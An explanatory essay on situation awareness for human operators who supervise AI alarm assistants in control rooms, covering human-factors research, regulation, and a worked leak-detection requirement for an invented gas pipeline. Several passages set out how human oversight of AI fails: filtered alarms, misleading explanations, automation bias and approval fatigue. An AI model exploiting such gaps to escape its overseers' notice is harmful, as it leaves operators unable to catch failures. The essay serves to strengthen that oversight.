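# Situation awareness as a safety requirement for human operators working with AI assistants

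## What situation awareness is and how AI monitoring changes the operator's job

Situation awareness is a person's up-to-date grasp of what is happening in the system they are responsible for, what it means and what will happen next. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, use the term for pilots, air traffic controllers, drivers, military commanders and the people who run refineries, power grids and pipelines. All of them have to notice trouble in time to act. Software now does a growing share of this monitoring, but employers still expect the operator, the person at the console, to step in when the software fails.

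The usual definition of situation awareness comes from the engineer Mica Endsley, who published it in 1988. It has three levels: perceiving what matters in a situation (level 1), understanding what it means (level 2) and projecting what will happen next (level 3). The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report largely about military operations, uses the same definition.

A driver on a motorway goes through all three levels in a second or two. She sees brake lights come on two cars ahead, infers that the whole lane is slowing, and expects the car directly in front to brake next, so she lifts her foot off the accelerator before it does. The steps take longer in a pipeline control room. Suppose an operator notices that the pressure downstream of a compressor station has fallen over ten minutes. A crew took a compressor out of service there that morning, but that would explain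 only a smaller drop, so the operator suspects a leak. The operator then estimates how long customers further along the line have before the pressure is too low for them.

Each level can fail even when the one before it succeeds. An operator can read the pressure correctly but blame the wrong cause, or find the right cause but misjudge the time left. Operators also go through the levels repeatedly. The *Human-system Interface Style Guide for ACORN Control System* (2026), which covers screen design for particle-accelerator control rooms, describes monitoring, detecting and selecting an action as a continuous loop of observation, interpretation and response.

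Awareness also belongs to a particular person in a particular role. Endsley's definition of team awareness requires every member to have the awareness their own responsibilities call for. The National Academies committee concludes that it is not enough for some members to have a piece of information if the member who needs it does not. Likewise, a pressure reading in an assistant's log adds nothing to the operator's awareness until the operator sees it and understands what it means. The committee also cites a meta-analysis in which Endsley found 47 studies, in various fields, where awareness predicted performance. The committee doesn't say how many studies looked for this link and failed to find it, so the 47 studies are better evidence that the link exists in many kinds of work than that it is strong.

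### Awareness of the process and awareness of the assistant

An AI assistant is software that uses machine learning or a language model to watch, filter, summarise or predict for an operator. The operator must be aware of the assistant's state as well as the pressures, flows and valves of the process itself. The assistant's state means whether it is running, what it covers, and how far its output can currently be trusted. Endsley (2018), in *A Model of Human Autonomy Interaction*, wrote that a person overseeing automation needs to know whether it is working, whether it is getting good data, whether it is inside the range of conditions it was programmed for, and whether its actions will meet the person's goals. The National Academies committee's longer list for AI systems includes the system's current assignments, its level of confidence and the actions it is about to take.

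An operator can have either kind of awareness without the other. If an assistant stops receiving data from two compressor stations, the operator may know the pressure precisely everywhere else and still misinterpret the lack of alarms from those two. The stations are now unmonitored, but on the screen they look the same as they would if all were well.

Older automation posed this problem too, but operators could learn its rules. *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (Endsley, 2023) gives two reasons why AI is harder to follow. First, machine-learning systems contain no distinct rules to inspect, and often even their developers cannot tell which features of a situation drive the output. Operators therefore build their mental model of the system, their working idea of what it does and when it fails, from experience, and often get it wrong. Second, the system may change as it learns, so a mental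 model that was once accurate can become misleading. Not every assistant keeps learning after an employer installs it, but an unexplained software update would have the same effect.

### One assistant on the market and one invented

Control rooms already have such assistants. In March 2026, Honeywell (2026) began selling the Experion Operations Assistant, which connects to the company's existing plant control system. It combines a site's historical data with live readings and uses language models to warn operators of problems before an alarm goes off. Honeywell reports that in pilots with companies including Chevron and TotalEnergies, the assistant predicted alarm incidents an average of 5 to 10 minutes before they would have happened.

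Honeywell (2025) announced the TotalEnergies pilot at the Port Arthur refinery in Texas in November 2025. BIC Magazine's *TotalEnergies pilots control room AI* reports that the refinery used the assistant on its delayed coking unit, which has tight operating windows and fast-moving conditions. In preliminary results, the assistant forecast only five potential events, with an average of 12 minutes' warning. Honeywell's March release doesn't give the number of false predictions or missed incidents, or any measure of how well operators understood the plant while using the assistant. The figures show that the software can predict some problems, but not that operators are ready for the ones it misses. Honeywell appears to have moved further toward autonomous control rooms, according to a June announcement in Hydrocarbon Processing, *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous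 control room operations for Borouge International* (2026).

In an invented control room, simpler than any real one, one operator watches a gas-pipeline network. Until recently, the operator saw every alarm in order of arrival and paged through the pressures station by station. The employer, meaning the organisation that deploys the assistant and sets the operator's work, then installed an AI alarm assistant. It filters the alarms and ranks those that remain, explains pressure changes, and writes a summary of the network every half hour. It does not open valves or start compressors.

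The operator of this invented network still makes every decision about the gas, but used to spend most of the shift reading alarms and comparing pressures, and now supervises a machine that does those things. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) describe the same change among people who oversee self-driving vehicles and drones. They point out that these people's attention drifts during long routine stretches, and then a rare hazard demands their full concentration at once.

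### Bainbridge's ironies

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, foresaw most of this in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), writing about process plants with far simpler computers. Bainbridge used "irony" to mean a set of circumstances whose result is the opposite of what one would expect. Designers think of the human operator as unreliable and try to remove them from the system. The operator is left with the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate, an arbitrary collection with little planned support. The more advanced the control system, the more may depend on the person left to handle the exceptions.

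An operator who only monitors also loses skill. Bainbridge gives the example of moving a process from one level to another. An experienced operator does this in a few smooth actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and makes the process oscillate around the target. These skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may now perform like a beginner. Operators usually have to take over when something has already gone wrong, and the work then requires more skill than average.

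The operator's picture of the current situation also suffers. Bainbridge observed that people who control a plant by hand keep in mind the results of their recent predictions and decisions about it, and that this picture takes time to build. Manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. The 5 to 10 minutes' warning in Honeywell's pilots looks short by comparison, though the comparison is rough because an operator in mid-shift does not start from nothing. The value of a warning depends on how much of the picture the operator already has when it arrives.

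If the employer installed a computer because it does the job better than a person, by weighing more factors more quickly, the operator also cannot verify its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether they look acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". The same problem arises in the invented pipeline, where the assistant ranks the alarms because there are too many for one operator to rank. One operator therefore cannot check the ranking either.

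### Why awareness falls, and why better software does not restore it

Endsley traces the loss of awareness in people who monitor automation to three causes: the information on display, vigilance, and mental engagement.

Less information reaches the operator, sometimes because of poor screen design and sometimes because the assistant is meant to filter alarms. In the hypothetical control room, the operator used to see a dozen trivial alarms from one stretch of pipe scroll past and sense that something there was unsettled. Now the assistant filters out all twelve, perhaps correctly in each case, and the operator never gets that impression. Bainbridge described a related effect in automatic controllers, which can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the trend is beyond control.

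Citing laboratory studies from around 1950, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention on a source where very little happens for more than about half an hour. Plants therefore rely on automatic alarms, but Bainbridge asked who would notice when the alarm system itself stopped working. Making operators write regular log entries does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Reading a half-hourly summary written by an AI assistant takes even less attention than writing log entries.

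Engagement drops because the operator receives conclusions instead of reaching them. An operator who works out why the pressure fell also checks the neighbouring stations, rules out other causes and learns what to expect next, while one who reads a correct explanation learns little beyond the cause. The size of the loss depends on how much of the work the machine takes over, and researchers have run many experiments on this question.

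People who have lost track in this way are out of the loop, meaning they have stopped following the process and are slow to notice or handle a failure. *Humanwashing* (2026), a critique of talk about humans "in the loop", describes the loop in Endsley's early work on the subject as primarily an information loop, the flow of knowledge about the system, as distinct from a control loop, the chain of command over it. The operator in the invented pipeline example is in the control loop, since no valve moves without them, but can be almost entirely outside the information loop. Guaranteeing operators the final say keeps them in the control loop but does not ensure that they know what the system is doing.

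*From Here to Autonomy* (Endsley, 2017) describes an automation conundrum in which the more automation a system has, and the more reliable it is, the less likely its human overseers are to be aware of critical information and able to take over when they must. People learn from a system's reliability that they don't need to watch it. Parts of Endsley's 2023 article have dated quickly, including the section on how limited AI still was, but the conundrum does not depend on AI being weak. A strong assistant gives more cause for concern than a poor one, at least about the operator's readiness.

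Better assistants make failures rarer but leave operators less prepared for each one. The automation conundrum alone does not establish which effect is larger, so it does not follow that better assistants make a plant more dangerous overall. The accident record shows that the loss of preparedness is real. Endsley cites a study of 26 automation-related accidents among major airlines between 1972 and 2013 in which pilots struggled to understand what the automation was doing, and names power-grid operations and oil drilling as fields where similar failures contributed to major accidents. These examples do not show which effect is larger either, because they leave out the accidents that automation prevented.

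Operators usually cannot tell when they are losing situation awareness, which makes it harder to compensate. Endsley reports a meta-analysis of 37 studies that found a very poor correlation between people's ratings of their own awareness and objective measures of it. In a survey of Tesla drivers, 46% believed that Autopilot improved their awareness, while 45% reported more complacency and 15% reported mind-wandering and fatigued driving. Some of the 46% may have been right part of the time, since a driver who doesn't have to steer can look around more. Endsley concludes that awareness becomes more variable with automation and that people are bad at telling when it is low. Asking operators to rate their own awareness is therefore a weak check, and researchers often prefer freeze probes, in which they pause a simulation, hide the screens and ask the operator about the situation.

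### Misuse, disuse, complacency and automation bias

In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley distinguished three ways people handle automation badly. Misuse is overreliance, which means using a tool when one should not or for a job it is not fit for, and they trace monitoring failures and biased decisions to it. Disuse means ignoring or switching off a tool that would have helped, and false alarms are a common cause. Abuse happens when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for how people will perform afterwards, so that the operator's role becomes a by-product of the automation.

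Misuse of automation is usually unintentional. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, describe the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose automated navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for a day or more before running aground. Lee and See also describe the opposite problem in paper mills, where some operators rejected automated controllers and lost their benefits.

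Complacency and automation bias are two narrower terms that describe how misuse comes about. Complacency is checking an automated system less often than its reliability warrants. An operator who seldom checks an assistant that is seldom wrong may therefore be behaving sensibly, and nobody can call them complacent without knowing how reliable the assistant is. Automation bias is accepting a machine's output over other available evidence. It produces errors of omission, where the operator does nothing because the machine flagged nothing, and errors of commission, where the operator acts on wrong advice. In the invented control room, it would be an error of omission if the assistant ranked a leak too low and the operator never looked into it. It would be an error of commission if the assistant attributed the falling pressure to rising demand and the operator started another compressor, although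 the flow meters showed no such demand.

According to the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), both complacency and automation bias affect experts as well as novices. Complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated task for the operator's attention, and simple practice does not overcome it. Automation bias affects teams as well as individuals, and neither training nor instructions prevent it. An employer who only tells operators in a manual to stay alert should therefore expect little benefit.

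### Why awareness is a safety requirement

Hazardous industries have to treat situation awareness as a safety requirement, because their safety cases include the operator as a component of the system. Other employers could accept everything above and still treat it only as good practice.

*Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, guidance from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the British workplace-safety regulator, treats the operator's response as part of any alarm function that protects against a major accident. The other parts are a sensor, a device that announces the alarm, and the equipment that carries out the response. Such a function can count as cutting the risk by a factor of up to ten or, under stricter conditions, by more than ten. It fails if the operator doesn't respond, just as it would if the sensor didn't work. The guidance leaves the reliability of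 a given operator to separate expert assessment.

Plants relatively commonly claim an operator's response to an alarm as an independent layer of protection, according to Logerot (2022), who asks in *Operator Response to Alarm Is an IPL, Now What?* whether they do enough to ensure the 90% chance of success that the claim assumes. In BIC Magazine's *Abnormal situation response*, the process-safety specialist Angela Summers breaks the operator's part into detecting the condition, understanding what is happening and taking the right action in the time available. Detecting and understanding are the first two levels of situation awareness, and judging the time available requires the third. Summers says many facilities claim credit for the operator's response without fully verifying any of these steps, and until someone tests it under realistic conditions "that layer of protection is still an assumption".

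An AI assistant also makes it harder to claim that the operator is an independent layer. In slides for engineers, HSE (2016) listed circumstances in which it would not credit the operator as a separate layer, including when the operator relies on the same sensor and announcing device as the basic control system, or has other demands on their time. HSE was not writing about AI assistants, but the reasoning extends to them. In the invented control room, the operator learns of trouble mainly through the assistant. If the assistant wrongly filters out an alarm, the operator does not respond, and both safeguards fail for the same reason. A safety case that listed the assistant and the operator as two layers would count one of them twice, unless the operator had another way of noticing trouble and kept using it.

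People have begun to make the same mistake with office software. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, object that companies and governments prescribe a human overseer for AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, as though the overseer's presence made the oversight reliable. Theirs is a position paper that relies on other people's studies, and it mostly concerns agents that write code rather than run pipelines. Still, the pattern is familiar, as users who must approve one step after another stop paying close attention to what they approve. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) similarly warns that users may keep prompting, reviewing and approving while paying only superficial attention to the details that need human judgment.

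For some systems, a very good assistant may be worth more than an alert operator, and an employer may be able to let the operator's awareness slip. But an employer who does so has to stop claiming the operator as a safeguard and show that the assistant and the automatic protections are enough on their own. Bainbridge argued that a plant should shut itself down if doing so is simple and cheap, and that a failure that runs its course within seconds needs an automatic response. If engineers cannot make that response reliable and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. The operator's awareness matters for failures that unfold over minutes or longer in a system that nobody can simply switch off, such as a gas network supplying homes and power stations in winter.

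## Writing the requirement: what the rules demand and what the operator must know

An employer that counts the operator as a safeguard has to write down what the operator needs to know, and how quickly. Few regulations use the words "situation awareness", but several require it under another name. Some bind the person at the controls, while others bind the equipment designer or the employer. It is easy to misread whom a rule binds because "operator" has different legal meanings. In US pipeline law, the "operator" is the company and the person at the console is the "controller", while the EU's AI Act uses "operator" for developers and employers alike.

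### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, requires developers of high-risk systems to build them so that people can oversee them effectively while they run. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, monitor it for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, override that output and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on it, which the Act calls automation bias. The developer can build some of the oversight measures into the product and leave others to the employer, but must identify them before the system goes on sale.

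Article 26 requires the employer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. The employer must also follow the developer's instructions, monitor the system, keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace.

Neither article puts a duty on the operator. Article 14 requires that an overseer be able to follow the system, not that anyone actually follows it at a given moment, so a developer could comply by providing an excellent screen that nobody watches. Article 26 closes part of the gap by requiring employers to give overseers the necessary support. An employer who gives the overseer three other jobs is hardly doing that, but the article sets no limit on the number of jobs. Both articles also concern awareness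 of the assistant rather than of the pipeline.

The invented pipeline's alarm assistant may or may not count as high-risk under the Act, whose Annex III lists AI systems intended as safety components in the supply of gas, water, heating and electricity. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, narrowed the term "safety component". A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure would endanger people or property. Tools that serve only user assistance, efficiency or convenience, in matters unrelated to safety, do not qualify. The alarm assistant should qualify under the second test once it chooses which alarms the operator sees, because its failure can then hide a leak. This should hold even if the developer, who determines the intended purpose,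 describes the assistant as a convenience that saves the operator some reading. The developer might still claim a separate exemption for listed systems that pose no significant risk because they do only narrow or preparatory work.

The amending law postponed Articles 14 and 26 without changing their wording. For systems listed in Annex III, they now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in products covered by the EU product-safety laws in Annex I, such as lifts and medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028. For some of those products, the Commission may also limit Article 14 where the product law already protects people equally well. The legislators gave the late arrival of technical standards as a main reason for the delay. Developers would expect those standards to explain what effective oversight means in practice, so for now each company has to work that out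 for itself.

An assistant already in use may remain exempt from both articles for much longer. The high-risk rules apply to a system that was on the market before the starting date only if its design changes significantly afterwards, and the exemption extends to later units of the same type and model. Developers and public authorities must bring systems meant for public authorities into compliance by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes. The law firm Cobalt points out that the regulation does not define how large a change has to be. This omission is awkward for software that a developer may update every few weeks.

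Developers of AI for critical infrastructure assess their own systems before selling them, without an outside body, and national authorities supervise the systems afterwards. The only related duty already in force is Article 4, on AI literacy. It used to require developers and employers to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. Since July 2026 they need only take measures to support that knowledge, and do not have to guarantee any individual's level of it. An employer can therefore comply without checking whether a particular operator understands the assistant.

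### Government guidance for control rooms

In December 2025 the US and Australian cyber-security agencies, CISA and ASD's ACSC, published guidance with partner agencies in Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It covers machine learning, language models and AI agents in operational technology, the computer systems that monitor and control physical equipment. The guidance is voluntary and is written for the companies that own the infrastructure.

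The agencies warn, as Bainbridge and Endsley did, that staff who rely too much on automation lose awareness and manual skills. The guidance recommends that companies train staff to check AI output against other sources, including other sensors and their own senses, and to know what to do when the output is wrong. It also recommends that companies set thresholds for reverting to systems without AI, and log the AI's decisions under its own identity so that investigators can trace them. Contracts should require the vendor to tell the company if it finds signs that the AI can give improper advice. The agencies also write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings, and that humans remain responsible for safety.

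The most useful recommendation about what the operator must know concerns error rates. The agencies want companies to know how often the system misses real faults and how often it raises false alarms, and to compare the false alarm rate with how often real faults occur. The comparison matters because faults are rare. Suppose that in the invented control room a fault worth acting on arises in one half-hour out of a thousand, or about once every three weeks. If the assistant catches 95% of these faults and wrongly flags 1% of the quiet half-hours, it will raise roughly ten false flags for every true one, and an operator will learn this within a few weeks on shift. But the assistant will miss a fault only about once every fourteen months, and an operator who works one shift in five will be on duty for a miss about once in six years. That is too rare for the operator to learn from experience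 what a miss looks like, so the employer has to teach it.

### Older rules that demand awareness in other words

The rule for seafarers is the plainest. Rule 5 of the international collision regulations requires every vessel to keep a proper look-out at all times by sight, hearing and all other available means, to make "a full appraisal of the situation and of the risk of collision". The marine insurer Britannia P&I reproduces the rule in *Rule 5 Look-out* (2024), a poster for crews, and US regulations contain the same sentence (FindLaw, *Look-out (Rule 5)*). The international regulations date from 1972, sixteen years before Endsley published her definition, but all three of her levels are recognisable in Rule 5, which covers seeing and hearing, appraising the situation, and judging what may happen next.

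Rule 5 formally binds the vessel, but in practice the master and the officer on watch have to carry it out. An officer who must use all available means can neither ignore the radar nor rely on it alone. But nobody checks an officer's appraisal as it happens, and the Royal Majesty drifted off course while the rule was in force. Courts and investigators mostly apply the rule after a collision, when they know what the look-out should have seen.

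Section 1b of the German Road Traffic Act comes closer to work with an AI assistant, because it lets a driver turn away from the traffic and the controls while the car drives itself. However, in the text printed by the legal publisher Haufe, the driver must remain "derart wahrnehmungsbereit" (ready to perceive to such a degree) that they can meet their duty to take over at any time. That duty arises when the system prompts them to take over, or when they notice, or should notice from obvious circumstances, that the system can no longer drive as intended.

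Section 1b lets drivers turn away only at Level 3 of the industry's six-step scale, according to *Autonomes Fahren* (2026) from the German parliament's research service, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages. At that level, the car drives itself in certain situations and usually gives the driver a few seconds' notice to take over. With ordinary driver assistance, turning away can still count as negligence, according to a paper from the Deutscher Bundestag. Level 3 cars must also record when control passes between the system and the driver. The record can show how late a driver took over, but not whether the driver was ready to perceive anything during the hour before. Few drivers have had to find out what "ready to perceive" means, since Mercedes-Benz and BMW announced early in 2026 that they were dropping Level 3 because of its cost and weak demand.

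The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission puts the burden on the design of the control room. Its staff review control rooms against NUREG-0711, the *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model*, which has the applicant work from the plant's functions to the crew's tasks, and from those tasks to the alarms, displays and controls. Towards the end, the applicant runs trained crews through accident scenarios in a realistic control room simulator and measures their situation awareness, their workload and how the simulated plant performed. NUREG-0711 is guidance for reviewers, not binding law, but it is the strictest of these regimes in one respect, because the applicant has to produce evidence about crews' awareness before the plant runs.

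The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has applied similar thinking to AI. Its March 2024 concept paper on machine-learning systems that assist people or work in a team with them includes the objective that the system should reinforce its user's situation awareness. The paper is guidance. EASA opened a consultation on formal specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025, and until it adopts them, applicants can use the concept paper mainly as an indication of what the agency is likely to look for. Article 14 of the AI Act applies to aircraft only indirectly. Under a July 2026 amendment to the European Union's basic aviation law, the Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules.

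US pipeline law puts most of its demands on the employer. The preamble to the control-room rule, published in the Federal Register as *Pipeline Safety Control Room Management/Human Factors* (2009), describes controllers as continuously tracking routine operations and watching for abnormal conditions as they develop. They work through SCADA, the computer system that collects readings from the field and sends commands back. *Control Room Management Frequently Asked Questions* (2018), guidance from the federal pipeline regulator PHMSA, applies the rule to pipeline "operators," meaning the companies that run pipelines.

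The rule, section 192.631 in the eCFR (the online edition of federal regulations), requires the company to provide "the information, tools, processes and procedures necessary for the controllers" to do their jobs. The company must also review each controller's workload about once a year so that controllers have "sufficient time to analyze and react to incoming alarms". Whenever field equipment changes, it must check that the screens still match the equipment. Every month it must list the safety-related points that have been taken off scan, had their alarms inhibited, or produced false alarms. It must arrange shifts that allow eight hours of continuous sleep, and it must use simulators or tabletop exercises to train controllers to recognise abnormal conditions.

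Inspectors check much of this on paper. Using a form in PHMSA's *Gas Control Room Management*, they grade whether the company has a process for shift hand-overs and whether the hand-overs they observe are adequate. They also question controllers. Inspectors using a checklist from the South Dakota Public Utilities Commission ask where to find the system's maximum pressures and what the controller does about a figure that looks unusual. From the answers, inspectors can tell whether controllers know the standing facts of their pipeline, but not whether they know its current state.

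Several of these checks can miss what an AI assistant does. A company's monthly list covers alarms that someone has deliberately switched off in the SCADA system. If an assistant filters alarms in a layer on top of SCADA, the filtered alarms still appear switched on in SCADA, although controllers never see them. A company that reads the rule literally might leave them off its list. It might also check that each number on the SCADA screen matches the right gauge in the field, but never check the assistant's sentence reporting that number. Extending both checks to the assistant would not require a new law.

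### Why "the operator shall maintain situation awareness" cannot be tested

If an employer summed up all these rules in its manual as "the operator shall maintain situation awareness," nobody could establish whether an operator had complied. The sentence does not identify what the operator should be aware of, and a gas network produces thousands of readings, most of which do not matter at any given time. It sets no time limit, so an operator who takes forty minutes to work out that the line has ruptured could claim to have regained awareness. It also does not specify the conditions it covers, and an operator who is fully aware on a quiet morning with the assistant working may know very little at four o'clock the next morning, after two stations have stopped sending data.

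Without a better measure, people judge whether an operator has met a situation awareness requirement by the outcome. If the operator missed a leak, they conclude that the operator had lost situation awareness, and their evidence for the loss is the missed leak. This reasoning is circular and cannot predict anything. An operator who understands the network poorly will always appear to comply if nothing goes wrong during the shift.

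The sentence also puts the duty on the operator, who is the person least able to fulfil it alone. The developer decides what the screen shows, and the employer decides how many alarms and tasks the operator handles and how much sleep they get. Operators cannot be relied on to report a problem either, because people judge their own awareness poorly.

Broad wording has a place in law. Rule 5 has survived half a century of new equipment because it does not list the equipment, so a court can apply it to cases that nobody foresaw. A court can use such a standard to judge conduct afterwards, but an employer needs to know in advance whether the control room works. The employer can keep the broad duty as a principle and write specific requirements beneath it, but must first find out what the operator needs to know.

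### Goal-directed task analysis

Endsley's method for finding out what an operator must know is goal-directed task analysis. An analyst interviews experienced operators one at a time, reads the procedures and watches people at work, then builds a tree that links the operators' goals to the decisions they must make and the information those decisions require.

The analyst begins with goals, the results the operator is trying to achieve. "Keep every customer supplied" and "detect and isolate a leak" are goals. "Acknowledge the alarm" is only a step, which would disappear with a different alarm system. The analyst breaks large goals into smaller ones until each is something an operator could be working on at a particular moment.

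The analyst then lists the decisions the operator has to make to reach each goal, usually phrased as questions, such as "Is gas escaping?" or "Which valves should I close?" The analyst can leave out questions with obvious answers, because the operator doesn't need help with them.

For each decision, the analyst asks what the operator would ideally want to know, then sorts the answers into the three levels of situation awareness. Starting from understanding and working back to the raw facts helps, because operators who start by listing readings tend to recite whatever is on their current screen. Finally, the analyst shows the draft to other experienced operators, who correct it and add what the first group forgot.

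The method deliberately leaves out technology. It records what the operator needs to know, whatever the source, so that designers can judge a screen against that need. This becomes a weakness with an AI assistant, because a tree that follows the method faithfully will cover the pipeline completely but contain no questions about whether the assistant is working. The analyst has to add those questions in a second pass. Experienced operators may not be able to supply them, because most of their experience predates the assistant, so the analyst also needs the developer's error rates and records of past failures.

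Goal-directed task analysis is also limited by what experts can put into words, and a skilled operator may be unable to explain why a trend looked wrong. It gives no times or priorities, even though two items in the same column may differ greatly in urgency. The times have to come from an engineering study of the hazard.

### Detecting and isolating a leak

The table covers one goal for the invented pipeline, "detect and isolate a leak". The last row comes from the second pass and concerns the assistant.

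| Decision | What to perceive | What to understand | What to project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is gas escaping? | Pressure and flow at both ends of each segment, and the age of each reading; calls from the public or field crews | How much of the drop planned work, demand and weather can account for | When the drop will pass the limit for a suspected rupture |
| Where is it? | Which stations show a fall, and which showed it first | Which segment, between which two valves, is losing gas | Which homes and roads are in danger if the gas ignites |
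| Close valves now, or confirm first? | Valve positions; crews working on the line; customers on the segment | Whether waiting would settle the question or only cost time | How long customers downstream will have gas; how much more will escape |
| Is the segment isolated? | Valve positions after the command; pressure on both sides of each valve | Whether the pressures are consistent with closed valves | When the segment will be empty; which other stations will need adjusting |
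| Can the operator rely on the assistant for this? | Which stations it has data from; which alarms it has filtered on this stretch; the time of its last summary | Whether its silence means "no fault" or "no data"; whether it has proved reliable in today's conditions | Which faults it is likely to miss, or explain away, in the next few hours |

US law supplies some figures for the first three rows. Under the pipeline regulations in the eCFR, a company must normally treat an unanticipated or unexplained pressure loss of more than 10% within 15 minutes as a notification of a potential rupture. It can set a higher threshold if it documents why the pipeline's normal fluctuations require one. It must contact the emergency services immediately after such a notification, according to PHMSA's *Pipeline Safety Requirement of Valve Installation and Minimum Rupture Detection Standards* (2022). On lines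 with the special shut-off valves now mandatory for many new pipes, the company must close those valves within 30 minutes of identifying a rupture.

The half-hour limit for closing the valves starts when the company identifies the rupture. The rules set no limit in minutes for the step between notification and identification, when the operator has to understand what is happening. An operator who took twenty-five minutes to recognise the rupture would still have the full half-hour to close the valves. A requirement for situation awareness therefore has to cover the time between notification and identification.

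The word "unexplained" also causes trouble when operators use an assistant, because explaining pressure changes is part of the assistant's job. Suppose a line in the invented network normally runs at 60 bar, and a leak lowers its pressure by half a bar a minute. (Real pressure would not fall in a straight line, but this keeps the sums simple.) The loss reaches 10%, or 6 bar, after 12 minutes, inside the 15-minute window. Now suppose the assistant attributes two-fifths of the fall to a compressor that a crew took out of service that morning. If the employer counts only the unexplained part, the loss is three-tenths of a bar a minute. That comes to 4.5 bar, or 7.5%, after 15 minutes, so the event never counts as a potential rupture. If the assistant attributes the whole fall to rising demand, there is no unexplained loss to count.

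The employer should therefore apply the limit to the whole drop and let an explanation lower the alarm only after the operator has checked it against a source other than the assistant. In this case the operator could use the flow meters, because rising demand draws more gas out at the customers' end, while a leak makes more gas enter the segment than leaves it.

The assistant's half-hourly summary does not help the operator detect a leak either, because a line can lose 10% of its pressure in 15 minutes, entirely between two summaries. The summary might help an incoming operator catch up at the start of a shift. To detect a leak, the operator needs live pressures and flows, and needs to know which of them have stopped updating.

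### A requirement that an operator can pass or fail

The table holds more than anyone could test at once, so the employer has to choose the items whose absence would let a leak go on. For the invented control room, the result might be this:

> When the pressure in any segment has fallen by more than 5% within ten minutes, the operator on duty at the console shall be able to state, within five minutes, which segment is affected, how much of the fall known work and measured demand account for, when the fall will reach 10% if it continues, which valves would isolate the segment, which customers would then lose gas, and whether the assistant is receiving data from the stations at both ends. This applies to every operator qualified for the console, at any hour of a shift and with one other routine task under way. It applies whether the assistant is working normally, has filtered out the first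 alarm, has given a wrong explanation, has lost data from one station, or is switched off.

Each part of this requirement supplies something missing from "the operator shall maintain situation awareness". The list states what the operator must know at all three levels. The requirement applies to the operator at the console, so a supervisor's knowledge does not count. The trigger is a pressure that anyone can look up afterwards, and two assessors watching the same exercise should agree on whether the operator knew the answers in time. How to run such exercises and how many operators have to pass are questions for testing.

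The five-minute limit is based on the hazard. Suppose the employer's engineers decide that the crew must isolate a ruptured segment within 30 minutes of the pipe failing, which is stricter than the American rule because the time is counted from the failure. In the example above, the pressure passes the 5% trigger after 6 minutes, leaving 24. The valves need 12 minutes to close, including time to repeat a command that fails. The engineers allow 2 minutes for the operator to decide, give the commands and have a colleague call the emergency services, and they keep 5 in reserve. That leaves the operator 5 minutes to find out what is happening. The operator would then have the answers by minute 11, a minute before the total loss reached 10%.

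If operators need eight minutes in trials, the employer cannot simply change the figure to eight. It has to find the other three minutes elsewhere, perhaps with faster valves or an earlier trigger, though an earlier trigger would produce more false alarms. It could also let the valves close automatically and stop relying on the operator for this hazard.

The test conditions matter as much as the time. An employer that tested operators only with the assistant working would be measuring their combined performance. If operators pass in that condition but fail when the assistant gives a wrong explanation, the assistant is detecting the problems, and the employer cannot claim the operator as a separate layer of protection. A test with the assistant switched off is easier than one with a wrong explanation, because the operator knows the assistant is off, while a wrong explanation gives the operator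 a reason to stop looking.

One requirement on the operator's knowledge creates others for the people who make that knowledge possible:

- The developer must show the age of every reading, and keep filtered alarms one step away from the operator.
- The employer must keep other tasks few enough that the operator can look up from them, rehearse the wrong-explanation case, and tell operators how often the assistant misses leaks.
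- The operator must read the hand-over notes, make the checks the employer has set, and speak up when too tired to work.

When an operator fails an exercise, the employer can check which of these duties was not met. Often the operator will have done their part. The division of duties may also matter after an accident, when a court has to apportion liability.

A requirement this specific has two risks. Operators may become very good at the five questions and pay less attention to everything else, and the next serious event may not begin with falling pressure. Employers can reduce the first risk by varying the segments, causes and hours they use in exercises. The second is a reason to repeat the analysis for other goals, and to keep the broad duty in the manual for events nobody thought of. Employers will also have to leave most goals without a timed requirement, because each requirement takes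 simulator time and staff, and a control room with two hundred of them would probably test none of them properly.

The requirement also goes out of date whenever the assistant is updated. US pipeline law requires companies to involve control-room staff when they plan physical changes to the pipeline, but a software update that alters how an assistant ranks alarms is not obviously a physical change. The employer can cover such updates by naming the tested version of the assistant in the requirement and repeating the wrong-explanation and lost-data exercises before a new version goes live. Repeating them every few weeks will be hard, which gives the employer a reason to insist on a contract that bars the developer from updating the assistant without the employer's consent.

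## Deciding how much monitoring to hand to the AI

Once there is a pass-or-fail requirement for operators' situation awareness, the employer can ask whether operators would still pass under any given division of work between them and the AI. Human-factors researchers describe such divisions by their degree of automation, meaning how much of a task the machine does, and have debated the drawbacks of a higher degree for thirty years.

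### Stages and levels

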